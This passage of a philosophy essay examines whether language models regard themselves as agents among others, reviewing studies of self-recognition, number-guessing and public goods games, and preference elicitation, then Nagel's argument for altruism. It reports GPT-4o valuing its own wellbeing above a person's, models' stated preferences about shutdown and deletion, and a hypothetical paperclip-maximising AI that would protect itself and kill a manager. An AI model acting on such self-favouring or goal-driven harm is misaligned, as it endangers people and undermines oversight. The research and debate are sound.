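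The difference between base and chat models also appears in larger systems. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), chat models, unlike base models, can recognise when they are producing a text themselves. It is less settled whether models can pick out text they wrote earlier. Blandfort and Pawar cite two studies in which models did so more often than chance, and another in which ten models consistently failed.

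### A self-model, a habit or a role

When a chat model replies that it is a language model, it may be reporting a belief about itself. In that case it has learned a self-model, a description of the machine that it applies to itself and uses to guide its behavior. It may instead have only a habit of giving certain replies to certain questions, with no effect on its other behavior. Or it may be playing a character. Murray Shanahan and co-authors argued in 2023 that this is the best way to understand chat models. On this view, the "I" in a reply belongs to a character called the assistant, just as it would belong to a pirate if the user had asked for one.

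Šekrst's small chat model seems to have described itself mostly out of habit. Its answers changed with the wording of the question, and most of its trained self-description disappeared when she left out the labels that mark whose turn it is to speak. Habit is a less plausible explanation of the guessing game, because several larger models worked out their part from the labels although no question called for a stock reply. But those models could still have been playing a role, since a character in a conversation also has to know which lines are its own.

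Two other findings support the role reading. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a pattern in chat models' internal numbers that accompanies behaving as the assistant. The researchers added this pattern to base models and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The models tended to complete them as helpful kinds of people would. This suggests that the assistant began as a mixture of human characters from the training text, and that chat training later added the idea that it was an AI. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* gave models various characters to play and asked which texts each character would claim as its own. It concludes that, to the extent that a model has a self, that self is the assistant character.

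Playing a part does not rule out having a self-model. Šekrst compares the language model to an actress who says she is Danish in the third act of *Hamlet* and denies it at any other time. The actress's life offstage settles which answer is true, but Šekrst argues that a language model has no offstage, because everything it produces comes from the same process of predicting text. An actress playing Gertrude would still leave the theatre if she smelled smoke, even if Gertrude would have stayed. One could test Šekrst's claim by looking for facts about the machine that similarly continue to guide it while it plays somebody else.

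For example, an operator might have a model play a Victorian butler. The files it reads for the game include a maintenance notice that the system with a certain serial number can now hold only 50 pages of text at once. The model can work out from other files that the serial number is its own. A guest then asks the butler to summarise a 300-page book. The habit of saying "I am an AI" would not help here. If the model relied only on the character, it would try to read the book straight through, since butlers have no such limit. A model that applied the notice to itself would read the book in sections and take notes, and it could still talk like a butler.

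With the ordinary assistant character, this test would not separate the two accounts, because most of what is true of the assistant is also true of the machine. If a model consistently used the description of the assistant to decide what the machine should do, it would have inclusion and identification by the definitions used here, even if the description began as a role. The accounts can be told apart when the machine changes, because a self-model should change with it and a character need not.

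Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, and the models became better at the kind of self-prediction they had practised. But fine-tuning also changed their behaviour, so their new self-descriptions partly described the models as they had been before the training. Another round of measurement and training might bring the descriptions up to date, but the researchers would again have to do the measuring.

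## How language models place themselves among other agents

A model can know that it is a language model without thinking of itself as one agent among others, which also requires parity. Researchers have looked for signs of parity by having models identify other models, play games against them, and choose between outcomes that affect themselves and outcomes that affect others. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

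### Recognising other models

In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what they call interlocutor awareness, a model's ability to work out which model it is dealing with and adapt to it. They used nine models from five families: GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. One model solved maths problems, completed code, summarised articles, or answered questions on general topics, elections and moral situations. Another model read one of these responses and guessed from a list which family had produced it.

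Every model family recognised its own texts best. Many models correctly identified more than 90 per cent of their own family's texts, but most did badly with other families' texts, apart from some success with GPT's. A model could get this result by naming its own family every time, so Choi and colleagues also give F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise false alarms. On the maths problems, the GPT models scored 0.37 for recognising GPT. If a fifth of the texts came from GPT models, a model that always answered "GPT" would score 0.33. Some of the apparent self-recognition may therefore come from a tendency of models to name their own family.

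A language model's ability to recognise another model seems to depend on having read that model's output. When identifying models released before their own training data ended, language models were right 33.8 per cent of the time, compared with 14.9 per cent for newer ones. Random guessing among the five model families would be right 20 per cent of the time.

Recognising texts is not enough for parity, since a wine taster can tell Burgundy from Bordeaux without thinking of either as anything like herself. Choi and colleagues came closer to testing for parity when they had one model write explanations to help another solve maths problems. They told the writer either the solver's name or only that the solver was "another agent". Telling the writer the name raised the accuracy of weaker solvers, such as Mistral-7B, by up to 10 per cent, and the writers gave these solvers more structured explanations.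 Strong solvers gained almost nothing. The gains were also more noticeable when a model wrote for itself or for another model in its family.

In another experiment, a model answered each question twice, once after being told which model would judge the answers and once without this information. The judge usually preferred the answer written for it. But when DeepSeek judged its own answers, those it wrote after being told it would be the judge won only 63 times for every 100 losses. It seems to have had an inaccurate picture of its own preferences, much as the models that Blandfort and Pawar tested did of their own behaviour.

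These models used what they knew about another model's abilities and preferences to help the solver or please the judge, as the researchers had asked. This doesn't show that they cared about the other model, since a teacher who cares only about her bonus might write the same explanation as one who cares about her pupils.

### Guessing what humans and AIs will guess

Games can show more directly what a model expects of other players. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) uses a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If they have all worked that out, the best guess is 22, and so on down to 0. A player should guess lower the more steps of this reasoning it expects the others to take. People most often guess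 between 22 and 33.

Kim had 28 models play 50 times against each of three kinds of opponent, described as humans, other AI models, and "AI models like you". Seven models, mostly older or smaller ones, did not distinguish clearly between the opponents or did so in odd ways. The other 21 guessed as follows:

| Opponents | Median guess | Mean guess |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 20 | 19.0 |
| Other AI models | 0 | 5.4 |
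| AI models like you | 0 | 3.7 |

Kim calls these 21 models self-aware and concludes that they rank themselves above other AIs, and other AIs above humans. The gap between humans and AIs is large and appears in all 21 models. The gap between other AIs and "AI models like you" is much smaller. Although 20 models had a lower mean against opponents like themselves than against other AIs, only eight had a lower median. Twelve already had a median of 0 against other AIs, so their medians could not be lower.

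An economist who thought AIs were good at game theory might guess 20 against humans and 0 against AIs without thinking she was an AI herself. The large gap between models' guesses against humans and against AIs is therefore evidence of how models describe the two groups, but not of where they place themselves. Only the words "like you" refer to the model itself, and it may interpret them as "as advanced as you". Researchers could test this by describing the opponents as the most advanced AI models and seeing whether the guesses fall just as far.

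The zeros suggest that the models did not treat similar opponents as exact copies of themselves. Copies that always answered alike would tie whatever number they chose, so 50 would be as good a guess as 0. Guessing 0 makes sense if the opponents are separate players who reason as well as oneself. If that is why the models guessed 0, they had parity in at least this respect, because they saw themselves and their opponents as the same kind of reasoner.

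### Playing against one's own name

Kim's game has a single prize, so a player has no way to help another without giving up its own chance of winning. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a public goods game, in which players can benefit each other. In each of 20 rounds, a player receives 10 points and puts as many of them as it likes into a common pot. The pot grows by 60 per cent, and the players share it equally. With two players, one who contributes C when the total is T ends the round with

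*(10 − C) + 1.6T / 2*

Each player gets 16 points if both contribute everything and 10 if neither contributes anything. But a player gets back only 0.8 of each point it contributes, so in any single round it does better by keeping all its points.

Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing a model with its own name. They also told it to prioritise either collective welfare or its own payoff, or gave it only the rules. In a second study they reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models every round whom they were playing, and stopped asking for their reasoning. The table shows the average difference in each model's contribution per round when it was told that its opponent shared its name, rather than that it was playing "another AI agent",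 and both players had the same instruction.

| | Collective, first study | Selfish, first study | Collective, second study | Selfish, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

The selfish players in the first study behaved somewhat like an agent that cooperates with its twin because it expects the twin to choose the same way. If both players contribute C points, each ends the round with 10 + 0.6C, so a selfish player who expects this should contribute everything. This reasoning does not explain why the players with the collective instruction contributed less to a supposed copy, since each point contributed adds 0.6 to the players' combined total whoever the other player is.

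In the second study, most of the differences shrank and some reversed, so it is doubtful that either pattern reflects a stable attitude toward copies. The reminders may have affected the first study's results. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4's output included a complaint about "the SEVENTH reminder" of the rules and its opponent.

It is also unclear whether the models realised that the opponent was supposed to be a copy. The instructions gave only the opponent's name, so GPT-4o had to know that it was GPT-4o to connect the opponent with itself. Claude Sonnet 4 once remarked that playing "Claude Sonnet 4" suggested its opponent was another AI and not a human, which is much less than recognising a copy. Long and Teplica did not test the models against a named model from another company, so some of the effect may come from naming any opponent.

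In a third study, four real copies of the same model played together, so only what they were told about each other varied. With the collective instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when it was given its own name, the reverse of its behavior in the first study. Llama 4 also contributed more under its own name with the collective instruction, but less with the selfish one. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. A model's name can affect how it plays, but models did not treat their own kind consistently across these experiments.

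### Choosing between oneself and a person

To find out how much weight a model gives to itself and to others, one can also make it choose between them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described two states of the world to a model, asked which it would prefer, and allowed it to answer only "A" or "B". They put many such pairs, drawn from 500 outcomes, to 23 models. They then looked for utilities, numbers measuring how much the model values each outcome, that would best explain its choices. They assumed that a model's utility for an outcome varies randomly around an average μ with a variance σ², so that it prefers x to y with probability

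*P = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )*

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The larger the model, the better such numbers predicted its choices.

To compare different amounts of a good X, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of N units:

*U(N) = a ln N + b*

"Utility Engineering" calculated GPT-4o's exchange rates between the wellbeing of different people and AIs, meaning the ratios of the amounts that had equal utility for the model. It measured wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, where one year in full health counts as 1. By this measure, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain people. The paper describes GPT-4o as selfish.

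These rates depend heavily on how steep the curves are, as an invented example shows. Suppose that N years are worth 0.5 ln N to the model if a person gets them and 0.5 ln N + 1 if the model does. One year for the model is then worth as much as 7.4 years for the person. If each variance is 1, the model will choose a year for itself over a year for the person 76 per cent of the time. If both curves are half as steep but still 1 apart, the model will make that choice just as often, but the exchange rate rises to about 55. A model whose choices depend little on quantities can therefore seem to have extreme values, even if it only moderately prefers one side.

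Critics also objected that the model had to choose even when it had no preference. Mazeika and colleagues had partly dealt with this by presenting each pair of outcomes in both orders. A model that always answers "A" when indifferent will then choose each outcome half the time, which the method correctly counts as indifference.

The wording of the question is a more serious problem. The question describes the options as "observations about the state of the world" and asks which implied state the model prefers. Learning that someone has saved ten people from a disease is different from deciding whether to save them, since the news may suggest other things about the world. When a critic reworded the question, GPT-4o's preferences between people of different nationalities became much weaker. One of the paper's co-authors also reported that exchange rates moved much closer to one for one when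 models could reason before answering. Neither check directly concerned GPT-4o's valuation of itself, which is also hard to interpret because nobody has said what a year in full health would be for a language model.

Later studies confirm that the method finds orderly preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), for example, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted about 94 per cent of choices not used in the fitting. But a model's preference between two descriptions may not influence what it does, as the paper's title indicates. Mazeika and colleagues had found some evidence that the utilities are connected to less restricted answers. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the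 highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Models' preferences also vary with the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to compare 50 outcomes, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there while writing a school essay. It did so for two regions while writing a video script, and for none in the other three conditions. The "I" in a video script is the user who will read it aloud, so the model may be choosing on the user's behalf. Trhlik and colleagues leave open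 whether a model's preferences change or only its idea of what the user expects.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five methods to measure eight models' preferences about the same 15 outcomes for themselves, such as shutdown, loss of memory and free time. The methods included choices between two outcomes, offers of points with a stated downside, and direct questions about exchange rates. Three models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. Among the other five, 87.6 per cent of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the method, and 12.4 per cent held across methods. Hung estimated that a reliable ranking would require about 38 methods.

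The preferences can even disappear when a model has to give something up to get or avoid an outcome. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested eight models on trade-offs involving shutdown, deletion, oversight and similar outcomes. According to Hung, they found coherent preferences in 10.4 per cent of the combinations of model and outcome type, and none at all in 54.2 per cent. None of these later studies repeated the comparison between a model's wellbeing and a person's, so that result still describes only how GPT-4o answered one form of question. It is weak evidence that the model would put itself first when it acts.

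### A conversation, a set of weights or a character

All these experiments assume that we know what counts as "the model itself". Choi and colleagues grouped models by family, Long and Teplica named a particular model, and Kim and Mazeika and colleagues left the word "you" unexplained. With people, the choice seldom matters, because a person's body, memories and personality normally stay together.

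In *The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025), Jan Kulveit argues that AI systems are often more like plants in this respect. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that share one root system. Cutting down one trunk leaves the others standing, so each trunk is in one sense an individual, but the whole grove is also a single organism. Kulveit lists several things that one might similarly call an individual AI:

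- a single conversation, which has its own history and may develop its own personality;
- the weights, meaning the trained numbers of a network, which can run many conversations at once;
- a model family that keeps its name and much of its character as its developers update it;
- a character, which can share its weights with other characters and which developers could recreate, at least roughly, by training a different network;
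- AI systems as a whole, if similar training leads them to act together without any plan.

Suppose a traveller uses an AI agent called Ada to book a room, and the hotel uses one called Max. Ada and Max are separate conversations running on the same weights. A second Ada, also running on those weights, is bargaining for another traveller. Next month the booking company will train a different network to play Ada. Which of these are other agents from the point of view of the Ada talking to Max?

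| If the agent is | Max | The other traveller's Ada | Next month's Ada |
|---|---|---|---|
| the conversation | another agent | another agent | another agent |
| the weights | the same agent | the same agent | another agent |
| the character | another agent | the same agent | the same agent |

A favour to Max is a favour to somebody else if Ada is the conversation, but it is more like a favour to Ada if Ada is the weights that both conversations share. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. A real fight is hard because whatever controls the right hand knows too much about what the left will do. Two conversations with the same weights do not share their thoughts in this way, but they may reason so similarly that their bargaining is less of a contest than it looks. The traveller and the hotel are still different parties, so the traveller pays more if Ada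 gives way.

Two AIs might also count as the same agent because they were trained on a shared reward. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* distinguishes this from sharing weights. Developers could have Claude and GPT take turns writing replies and train them as a single player. Their weights would differ, but training would push each to help the pair. Conversely, one network could write the parts of several players in a text, with each player rewarded separately. If developers rewarded Ada only for low prices and Max only for high ones, training would encourage them to compete even though they used the same weights.

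*How to Count AIs*, an article on legal responsibility for AI agents, observes that what looks like one agent is often a group of instances running on several models. To determine which AI caused some harm, a court must first decide what counts as one AI.

How to interpret the experiments also depends on which unit counts as the agent. In the public goods game, a model told to maximise its own payoff should keep its points if the agent is a single conversation that considers only the present round. If the agent is the weights and real copies are playing, all the payoffs belong to it, so it should contribute everything because the pot grows by 60 per cent. A full contribution could therefore reflect generosity if the agent is the conversation, or self-interest if it is the weights. Questions about shutdown are just as ambiguous, because a conversation ends whenever its user stops replying,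 deleting the weights ends every conversation that runs on them, and a character might survive both on another network. Hung notes that a test of preferences may fail to distinguish between the model, the instance and the persona.

There is little evidence about which of these units models take themselves to be. The self-index that Li and colleagues found marks one side of a conversation, whereas the self-descriptions that Blandfort and Pawar studied fitted AI assistants in general. A model might use whichever unit its task requires, as a footballer thinks of herself sometimes as a striker and sometimes as part of the team. But the footballer is one person, distinct from her teammates, however she thinks of herself, and there may be no comparable fact about which unit a model is.

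### Other players and their interests

If we count each player in the public goods game as one agent, as the rules do, the last round is a useful test of whether a player cares about the other's points. Earlier in the game, a selfish player may contribute to encourage the other to do the same. In round 20 there is no later round in which the other could respond. Contributing a point then costs the player 0.2 overall and gives the other 0.8. Suppose the player values each of the other's points at w times one of its own. It should contribute if

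*0.8 + 0.8w > 1*

which means that w is greater than a quarter.

In Long and Teplica's second study, Llama 4 stopped cooperating in the last round whatever its instructions, even when they told it to prioritise mutual benefit. A player would behave this way if it understood that it was one of two players whose choices affect each other, but gave the other's points little or no weight. When GPT-4o was told to prioritise mutual benefit, or was given only the rules, its contributions held steady or rose, regardless of how Claude Sonnet 4 played. GPT-4o may have given the other player's points some weight, or may simply have had a habit of cooperating.

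Llama 4's behaviour does not prove that it would ignore the interests of people or other agents outside the game. Economics texts often discuss selfish play in the last round, and the model could have learned this behaviour from them. Also, nobody lost anything when Llama 4 kept its points. An agent that cared a great deal about others could reasonably decide that points in a simulated game were not among their interests. A better test would turn the other player's points into something that matters, such as meals for a food bank, and measure whether the model gave more in the last round.

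## Whether seeing oneself as one among many would lead to altruism

Suppose a model plays the version of the public goods game in which the other player's points become meals for a food bank. It knows which player it is and thinks of the other player as an agent like itself, but in the last round it keeps all its points. It has inclusion, identification and parity, but other people's hunger does not motivate it to share. Nagel's original argument implies that such a model is inconsistent, because anyone who has the first three parts of the view ought to have practical acceptance too. His critics reply that the model may be unkind but has made no mistake in reasoning, and Nagel later conceded much of this.

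### Sturgeon's objection

The criticism that led Nagel to abandon the argument came from Nicholas Sturgeon, in *Altruism, solipsism, and the objectivity of reasons* (1974). Sturgeon distinguished three kinds of judgment about reasons. A self-regarding judgment says that I have a reason to promote something. An other-regarding judgment says that someone else has one. An impersonal judgment says that a certain person has one, and leaves open whether that person is me. As Thomas explains, Sturgeon took Nagel to require two things of a rational agent:

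- *Condition C*: its impersonal judgments have the same motivational content for it as its self-regarding judgments.
- *Condition C′*: its other-regarding judgments also have the same motivational content for it as its self-regarding judgments.

In Sturgeon's reconstruction, someone who accepts a purely subjective reason violates both conditions, and violating C amounts to dissociation. A dissociated person must reject what Sturgeon called the Impersonality Thesis, which holds that an impersonal sentence can say whatever a first-person sentence says, and say it equally well. Rejecting the thesis means believing that something special about oneself cannot be captured by any impersonal description, which is a form of solipsism.

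Sturgeon attacked each step of this argument. His most damaging objection is to the claim that subjective reasons lose their motivational content when stated impersonally. Suppose a baseball player judges that the runner on first base has a reason to try to steal second. The judgment contains no "I", and the reason may be purely subjective. But if the player knows that he is the runner on first base, the judgment may well motivate him to run.

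To exclude such cases, Nagel has to assume that someone who makes an impersonal judgment sets aside the knowledge of who he is, and that a judgment moves people only if they recognise it as a judgment about their own reasons or can infer such a judgment from it. Without the second assumption, the judgment about the runner might still move the player after he had set aside who he was. But if both assumptions are true, no impersonal judgment can move anyone, because a person has to connect a judgment to himself to be moved by it, and the impersonal standpoint leaves out everything he could use to do so. This applies to objective reasons as well as subjective ones, so altruists would violate condition C too.

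A defender of Nagel could reply that I needn't know which person I am to know that I am a person. If everyone has a reason to protect T. N.'s gouty toes, then I have one, whoever I am. But Sturgeon had a stricter idea of the impersonal standpoint. People who take it up can't even know how to express things in the first person, so they could not conclude "I have a reason".

The less strict standpoint seems closer to what Nagel had in mind, but he still has to explain why it is a fault to be moved by a subjective reason only after learning that it is one's own. When an announcer says that ticket 318 has won the raffle, everyone in the hall understands what the winner has reason to do, but only the person who finds 318 on his ticket gets up. He need not think he is more real than the others. An egoist can say that all reasons of self-interest work the same way.

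### Somebody ought to do it

Piper raises a similar doubt in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*. A judgment about what someone has reason to do might move an agent only if the agent also believes it is that person. For example, everyone in an office may agree that somebody ought to clean the fridge, but nobody does it until they see on the rota that it is their turn.

Nagel could answer that they have all accepted a justification for cleaning the fridge but fail to act on it. This is consistent with his definition of motivational content, but it makes it hard to tell from behaviour whether an agent has practical acceptance, because an agent that has it and never acts on it looks the same as one that lacks it.

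Piper also argues that Nagel's claim is far too strong, because it would require altruism in every case. If I accept a justification for acting when, and only when, I judge that I have an objective reason to act, it is hard to see how a subjective reason could ever outweigh an objective one. There is always some objective reason to help somebody, so I could never justify not helping.

Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, argues that Nagel's argument fails, and that any argument of its kind must. One reason to suspect this is that inclusion, identification and parity concern only how an agent describes the world. Two agents could describe everyone, themselves included, in the same way and still want different things. An agent who already accepts certain reasons may have to accept others to be consistent, but a description of the world does not supply the first reason.

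### What Nagel gave up and what he kept

Nagel weakened his conclusion in stages. In a postscript that Korsgaard quotes, he wrote that his argument established only that there is an objective reason corresponding to every subjective one. If I have a reason to get rid of my headache, everybody has a reason to want it gone, but my own reason may have extra force for me. In *The View from Nowhere* he gave up this weaker conclusion too. He now thought that some reasons hold only for the agent, including reasons that come from personal projects like climbing Kilimanjaro and from special obligations to one's family.

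Nagel had explained most of this in his 1979 lectures, published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values. In one example, a man in hospital with severe burns understands why his pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why his groaning neighbour's pain gives the neighbour a reason to take one. But he asks how his neighbour's pain could give *him* a reason to want the neighbour to have one. Nagel called the question crazy. The reason is that the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the man's own. Nagel also argued that if you and a stranger are both injured and you have one dose of painkiller, you should give it to the stranger if the stranger's pain is much worse.

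Nagel did not think that all of a person's desires give everyone a reason to act. Someone who badly wants to play all the Beethoven piano sonatas by heart has a reason to practise, but other people have little reason to care whether he succeeds. As a rough rule, Nagel suggested that desires we find ourselves with, such as wanting a pain to stop, give everyone a reason, while desires we adopt give reasons mainly to us.

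Nagel also changed his charge against the egoist. Hume had imagined someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. In the lectures, Nagel allowed that such a person might not contradict himself or have false expectations, but still thought him unreasonable. He also accepted that a judgment about an agent-relative reason commits me to wanting something only when I apply it to the person I happen to be. In 1970 he had treated that limit as a sign of dissociation.

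But he still held that a judgment about an agent-neutral reason has motivational content "even before it is brought back down to the particular perspective" of whoever makes it. He thus kept practical acceptance for part of ethics, on the ground that "beings like ourselves" can't help forming an impersonal picture of the world with themselves in it and asking whether anything in the picture is worth wanting. This may well be true of people, but it is a fact about how people think and doesn't show that practical acceptance follows from the other three parts of the view. Mapper, the warehouse robot, can put itself on its map without asking what would be worth wanting for everyone in the warehouse.

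### Reasons that people share

Korsgaard believes that Nagel's project can succeed if one understands objective reasons differently. She distinguishes two ways something can be a reason for everyone. In what she calls Objective Realism, values are there for all of us, as sunlight is, and would be there even if nobody existed to respond to them. In what she calls Intersubjectivism, a value begins as somebody's, and others come to share it because of people's attitude towards one another. In Intersubjectivism, your headache is bad for everyone because it is bad for you. Intersubjectivists also tend to deny that one can add up different people's happiness, since the total would not be good for anyone in particular.

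Korsgaard applies this to the personal projects that Nagel had come to treat as merely agent-relative. Someone who climbs mountains can usually say what is good about it, such as the views, the struggle with the weather or the mastery of fear. Another person can understand this and may even come to share the ambition. She concludes that if somebody near us needs immediate help to carry out an ambition, we have a reason to give it, which comes from respect for the person and not from any value the climb has in itself.

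Korsgaard's account fits ordinary life better than the demand that everybody promote a single total of value. It also explains what it would be like to have practical acceptance. But on this account, the motive to help comes from respect, and an agent could have inclusion, identification and parity without respect. The ruthless negotiator, for example, knows that the people across the table have ends, and describes her own ends in the same terms. Korsgaard would say that the negotiator wrongs these people if she gives their ends no weight, but this moral criticism doesn't show that the negotiator has misunderstood what she and they are.

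### Whether "I am A" adds anything

In 2026 Thomas, writing in an undergraduate philosophy journal, tried to revive Nagel's conclusion without using the idea of motivational content. He imagines an omniscient being that is not anybody in the world but controls what everyone does. It knows what every experience is like, including A's sense of being A and B's sense of being B. When it decides what A will do, it has no reason to put A's interests before B's, because A and B are equally real.

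If the being now jumps into A's mind, it might think, "I am A, so A's happiness is now mine, and I have a reason to favour it." Thomas objects that the being has learned nothing from the jump, because it already knew that A has the experience of being A. If "I am A" is not new information, it cannot create a reason that did not exist before. Thomas concludes that anyone who favours his own interests because they are his own must be treating other people's sense of self as less real. He likewise argues that if Sturgeon's runner fully accepted the impersonal standpoint, he would not have to forget that he was the runner, because he would see no reason to promote this runner's interests over those of any other player.

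Lewis's example of two gods, each of whom knows everything about their world except which god he is, helps to test the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view that would support Thomas, on which "a beer now would make me happy" states the same fact as a sentence giving the speaker's name and the exact time. On this view, "I am A" adds no fact about the world. But when a god learns that he is the one a tree is about to hit, it becomes rational for him to step to the left, whether or not we call what he learned information.

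Thomas agrees that self-location is fundamental to agency, because it tells an agent which actions are open to it. If the being finds that it can wiggle A's toes and nobody else's, it can infer that it controls A. He denies only that self-location can generate a reason.

The egoist, however, does not need "I am A" to add a fact. The principle of egoism, that every person has a reason to promote his or her own interest, does not contain the word "I". If the principle is true, the omniscient being knew before the jump that A had a reason to favour A. After the jump, A is the one deciding, so A's reasons are the ones that bear on the decision. Similarly, learning that it is now three o'clock does not change the train timetable, but it may give me a reason to run for a train. To refute the egoist, Thomas would have to show that the principle is false, and showing that "I am A" adds no fact does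 not do this.

A further difficulty, which matters more for minds unlike ours, is that a being can be impartial without promoting anyone's interests. The omniscient being treats people equally because it has no reason to favour any of them. Thomas distinguishes this from having a reason to promote everyone's interests, and he notes that nothing in the thought experiment gives the being a reason to accept that decisions should promote interests. It would be just as impartial if it let everyone starve, or made everyone work on something that none of them wanted.

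### An AI that wants only paperclips

Suppose an AI wants only one thing, that as many paperclips as possible exist. Its model of the world includes the computer it runs on. It knows that this computer is its own, and it can recognise itself under descriptions it has never met before. It thinks of itself, people and other AIs as agents that can have reasons to act. In Nagel's notation, the reason it acts on is this:

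*R(A) = A will increase the number of paperclips.*

The AI's principle is that everyone, including humans, has a reason to increase the number of paperclips. R does not contain p, so the reason is objective by Nagel's definition.

The AI also has practical acceptance. When it judges that the manager has a reason to run her machines overnight, it wants her to do so, and it will send her more steel if she runs short. It would be equally motivated if it were the manager itself. Its impersonal, self-regarding and other-regarding judgments all have the same motivational content, so it satisfies both of Sturgeon's conditions and is not dissociated. It does not treat itself as more real than anyone else, and would let the manager melt it down if this led to more paperclips in the long run. It would also melt down the manager, giving no weight to her interest in staying alive.

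The AI will usually protect itself because it is good at producing paperclips. This doesn't make it an egoist, since Nagel allowed subjective reasons that derive from objective ones.

Asking the AI how it would like the same treatment will not help either. If you threaten to dismantle its computer, it will think you have a reason to stop, but only because there will otherwise be fewer paperclips, not because it dislikes what you are doing. The imagined tormentor in Nagel's argument does think his own dislike would give others a reason to stop, so consistency requires him to think the same about his victim's. This argument doesn't apply to the AI, because it doesn't treat its own dislike as a reason in the first place.

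Nagel's formal requirement therefore doesn't lead to altruism on its own. It does so in people because they begin with self-interest. I take the fact that a pill will cure my headache as a reason to swallow it, and the argument requires me to drop the word "my". The AI's reason doesn't contain that word. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) mentions a more disturbing example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, a perfectly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. "A will increase the amount of suffering" has no free p in it either, so this Caligula could pass Nagel's test.

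The result would be different if the AI described its reason in another way. Suppose it wanted paperclips only because they satisfied a goal of its own:

*R(A) = A will satisfy p's goal.*

This R does contain a free p. If Nagel's original argument were sound, the AI could avoid dissociation only by giving weight to the satisfaction of anyone's goals, including the manager's goal of staying alive. The same is true of an agent like AIXI if it acts for the sake of its own reward. So Nagel's argument applies more readily to a selfish machine than to one that doesn't care about itself.

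The argument could also start from somebody else's self-interest. If the AI judged that the manager's headache gave her a reason to take an aspirin, Nagel could ask whether this judgment motivated the AI at all. But the AI can avoid making the judgment. To deal with her successfully, it needs to predict that she will take an aspirin, and it can do that without deciding whether she has a reason to. It still thinks of her as an agent with reasons, but it believes that all of them concern paperclips and that she strangely fails to recognize them.

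Nagel's later view offers a little more, because it does not require the agent to have interests of its own. In The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, he treated the way things appear to everybody as evidence about value. People with burns, for example, want the pain to stop without being taught to. The AI may know all about this evidence, and Nagel could say that it would then be unreasonable to deny that pain is bad. But by his own account the denial need not be inconsistent, and his reason why we must take the evidence seriously was about beings like us. His rough rule about desires doesn't fit the AI well either. The AI never chose to want paperclips, so the rule would seem to give the rest of us some reason to supply them.

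### Prisoners who can see what others see

The paperclip AI is imaginary, but psychologists have studied people who understand others and seem not to care about them. Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers published an experiment on psychopathic prisoners in 2018. The prisoners looked at pictures of a human figure, or avatar, with dots around it, and had to verify how many dots they or the avatar could see. In some pictures the prisoner could see two dots and the avatar only one, because the other dot was behind the avatar.

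Most people take longer to report the number the avatar sees when it differs from the number they see, because their own view interferes. They also take longer to report their own number when the avatar's is different, although the avatar is then irrelevant. The psychopathic prisoners showed the usual interference from their own view, but the avatar's view interfered less than usual when they reported their own. According to Medical Xpress (2018), they could report the avatar's view accurately when the task asked for it. *Visual perspective taking neural processing in forensic cases with high density EEG* sums up the finding by saying that psychopaths represent other people's perspectives when this serves a goal, but can ignore them when it does not.

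The finding fits the idea that someone can describe the world from another person's position without that description having its usual influence. However, it concerns what someone can see rather than what they have reason to do. It is also uncertain what the task measures. Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos found in *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* (2018) that interference was equally strong in social and non-social conditions, so it might not come from representing another mind.

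Research on how well psychopathic people understand feelings is also mixed. According to *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, several studies found no substantial deficit. In two others, psychopathic participants or young people with similar traits succeeded at the task but had unusual brain activity. We can't tell from these results whether any of them fully see themselves as one person among many. If some do, they are counterexamples to the claim that this view always motivates altruism, though Nagel could still say that they are unreasonable.

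### What a critic of the orthogonality thesis has to show

The paperclip AI fully views itself as one agent among many, and it can be as intelligent as we like. If such an AI is possible, the orthogonality thesis survives even if every agent must have this view and Nagel's original argument is sound. A critic of the thesis therefore has to show that the AI is impossible, not just unreasonable.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a restricted version of the orthogonality thesis, on which highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal, except goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or are too complicated to use. He argues that anyone who denies this must believe that there is some goal that no efficient algorithm in the real world could have. They must also believe that a human society with a strong motive, huge resources and a million years could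 not build an algorithm with that goal, and that a rich and determined society could not achieve the goal itself.

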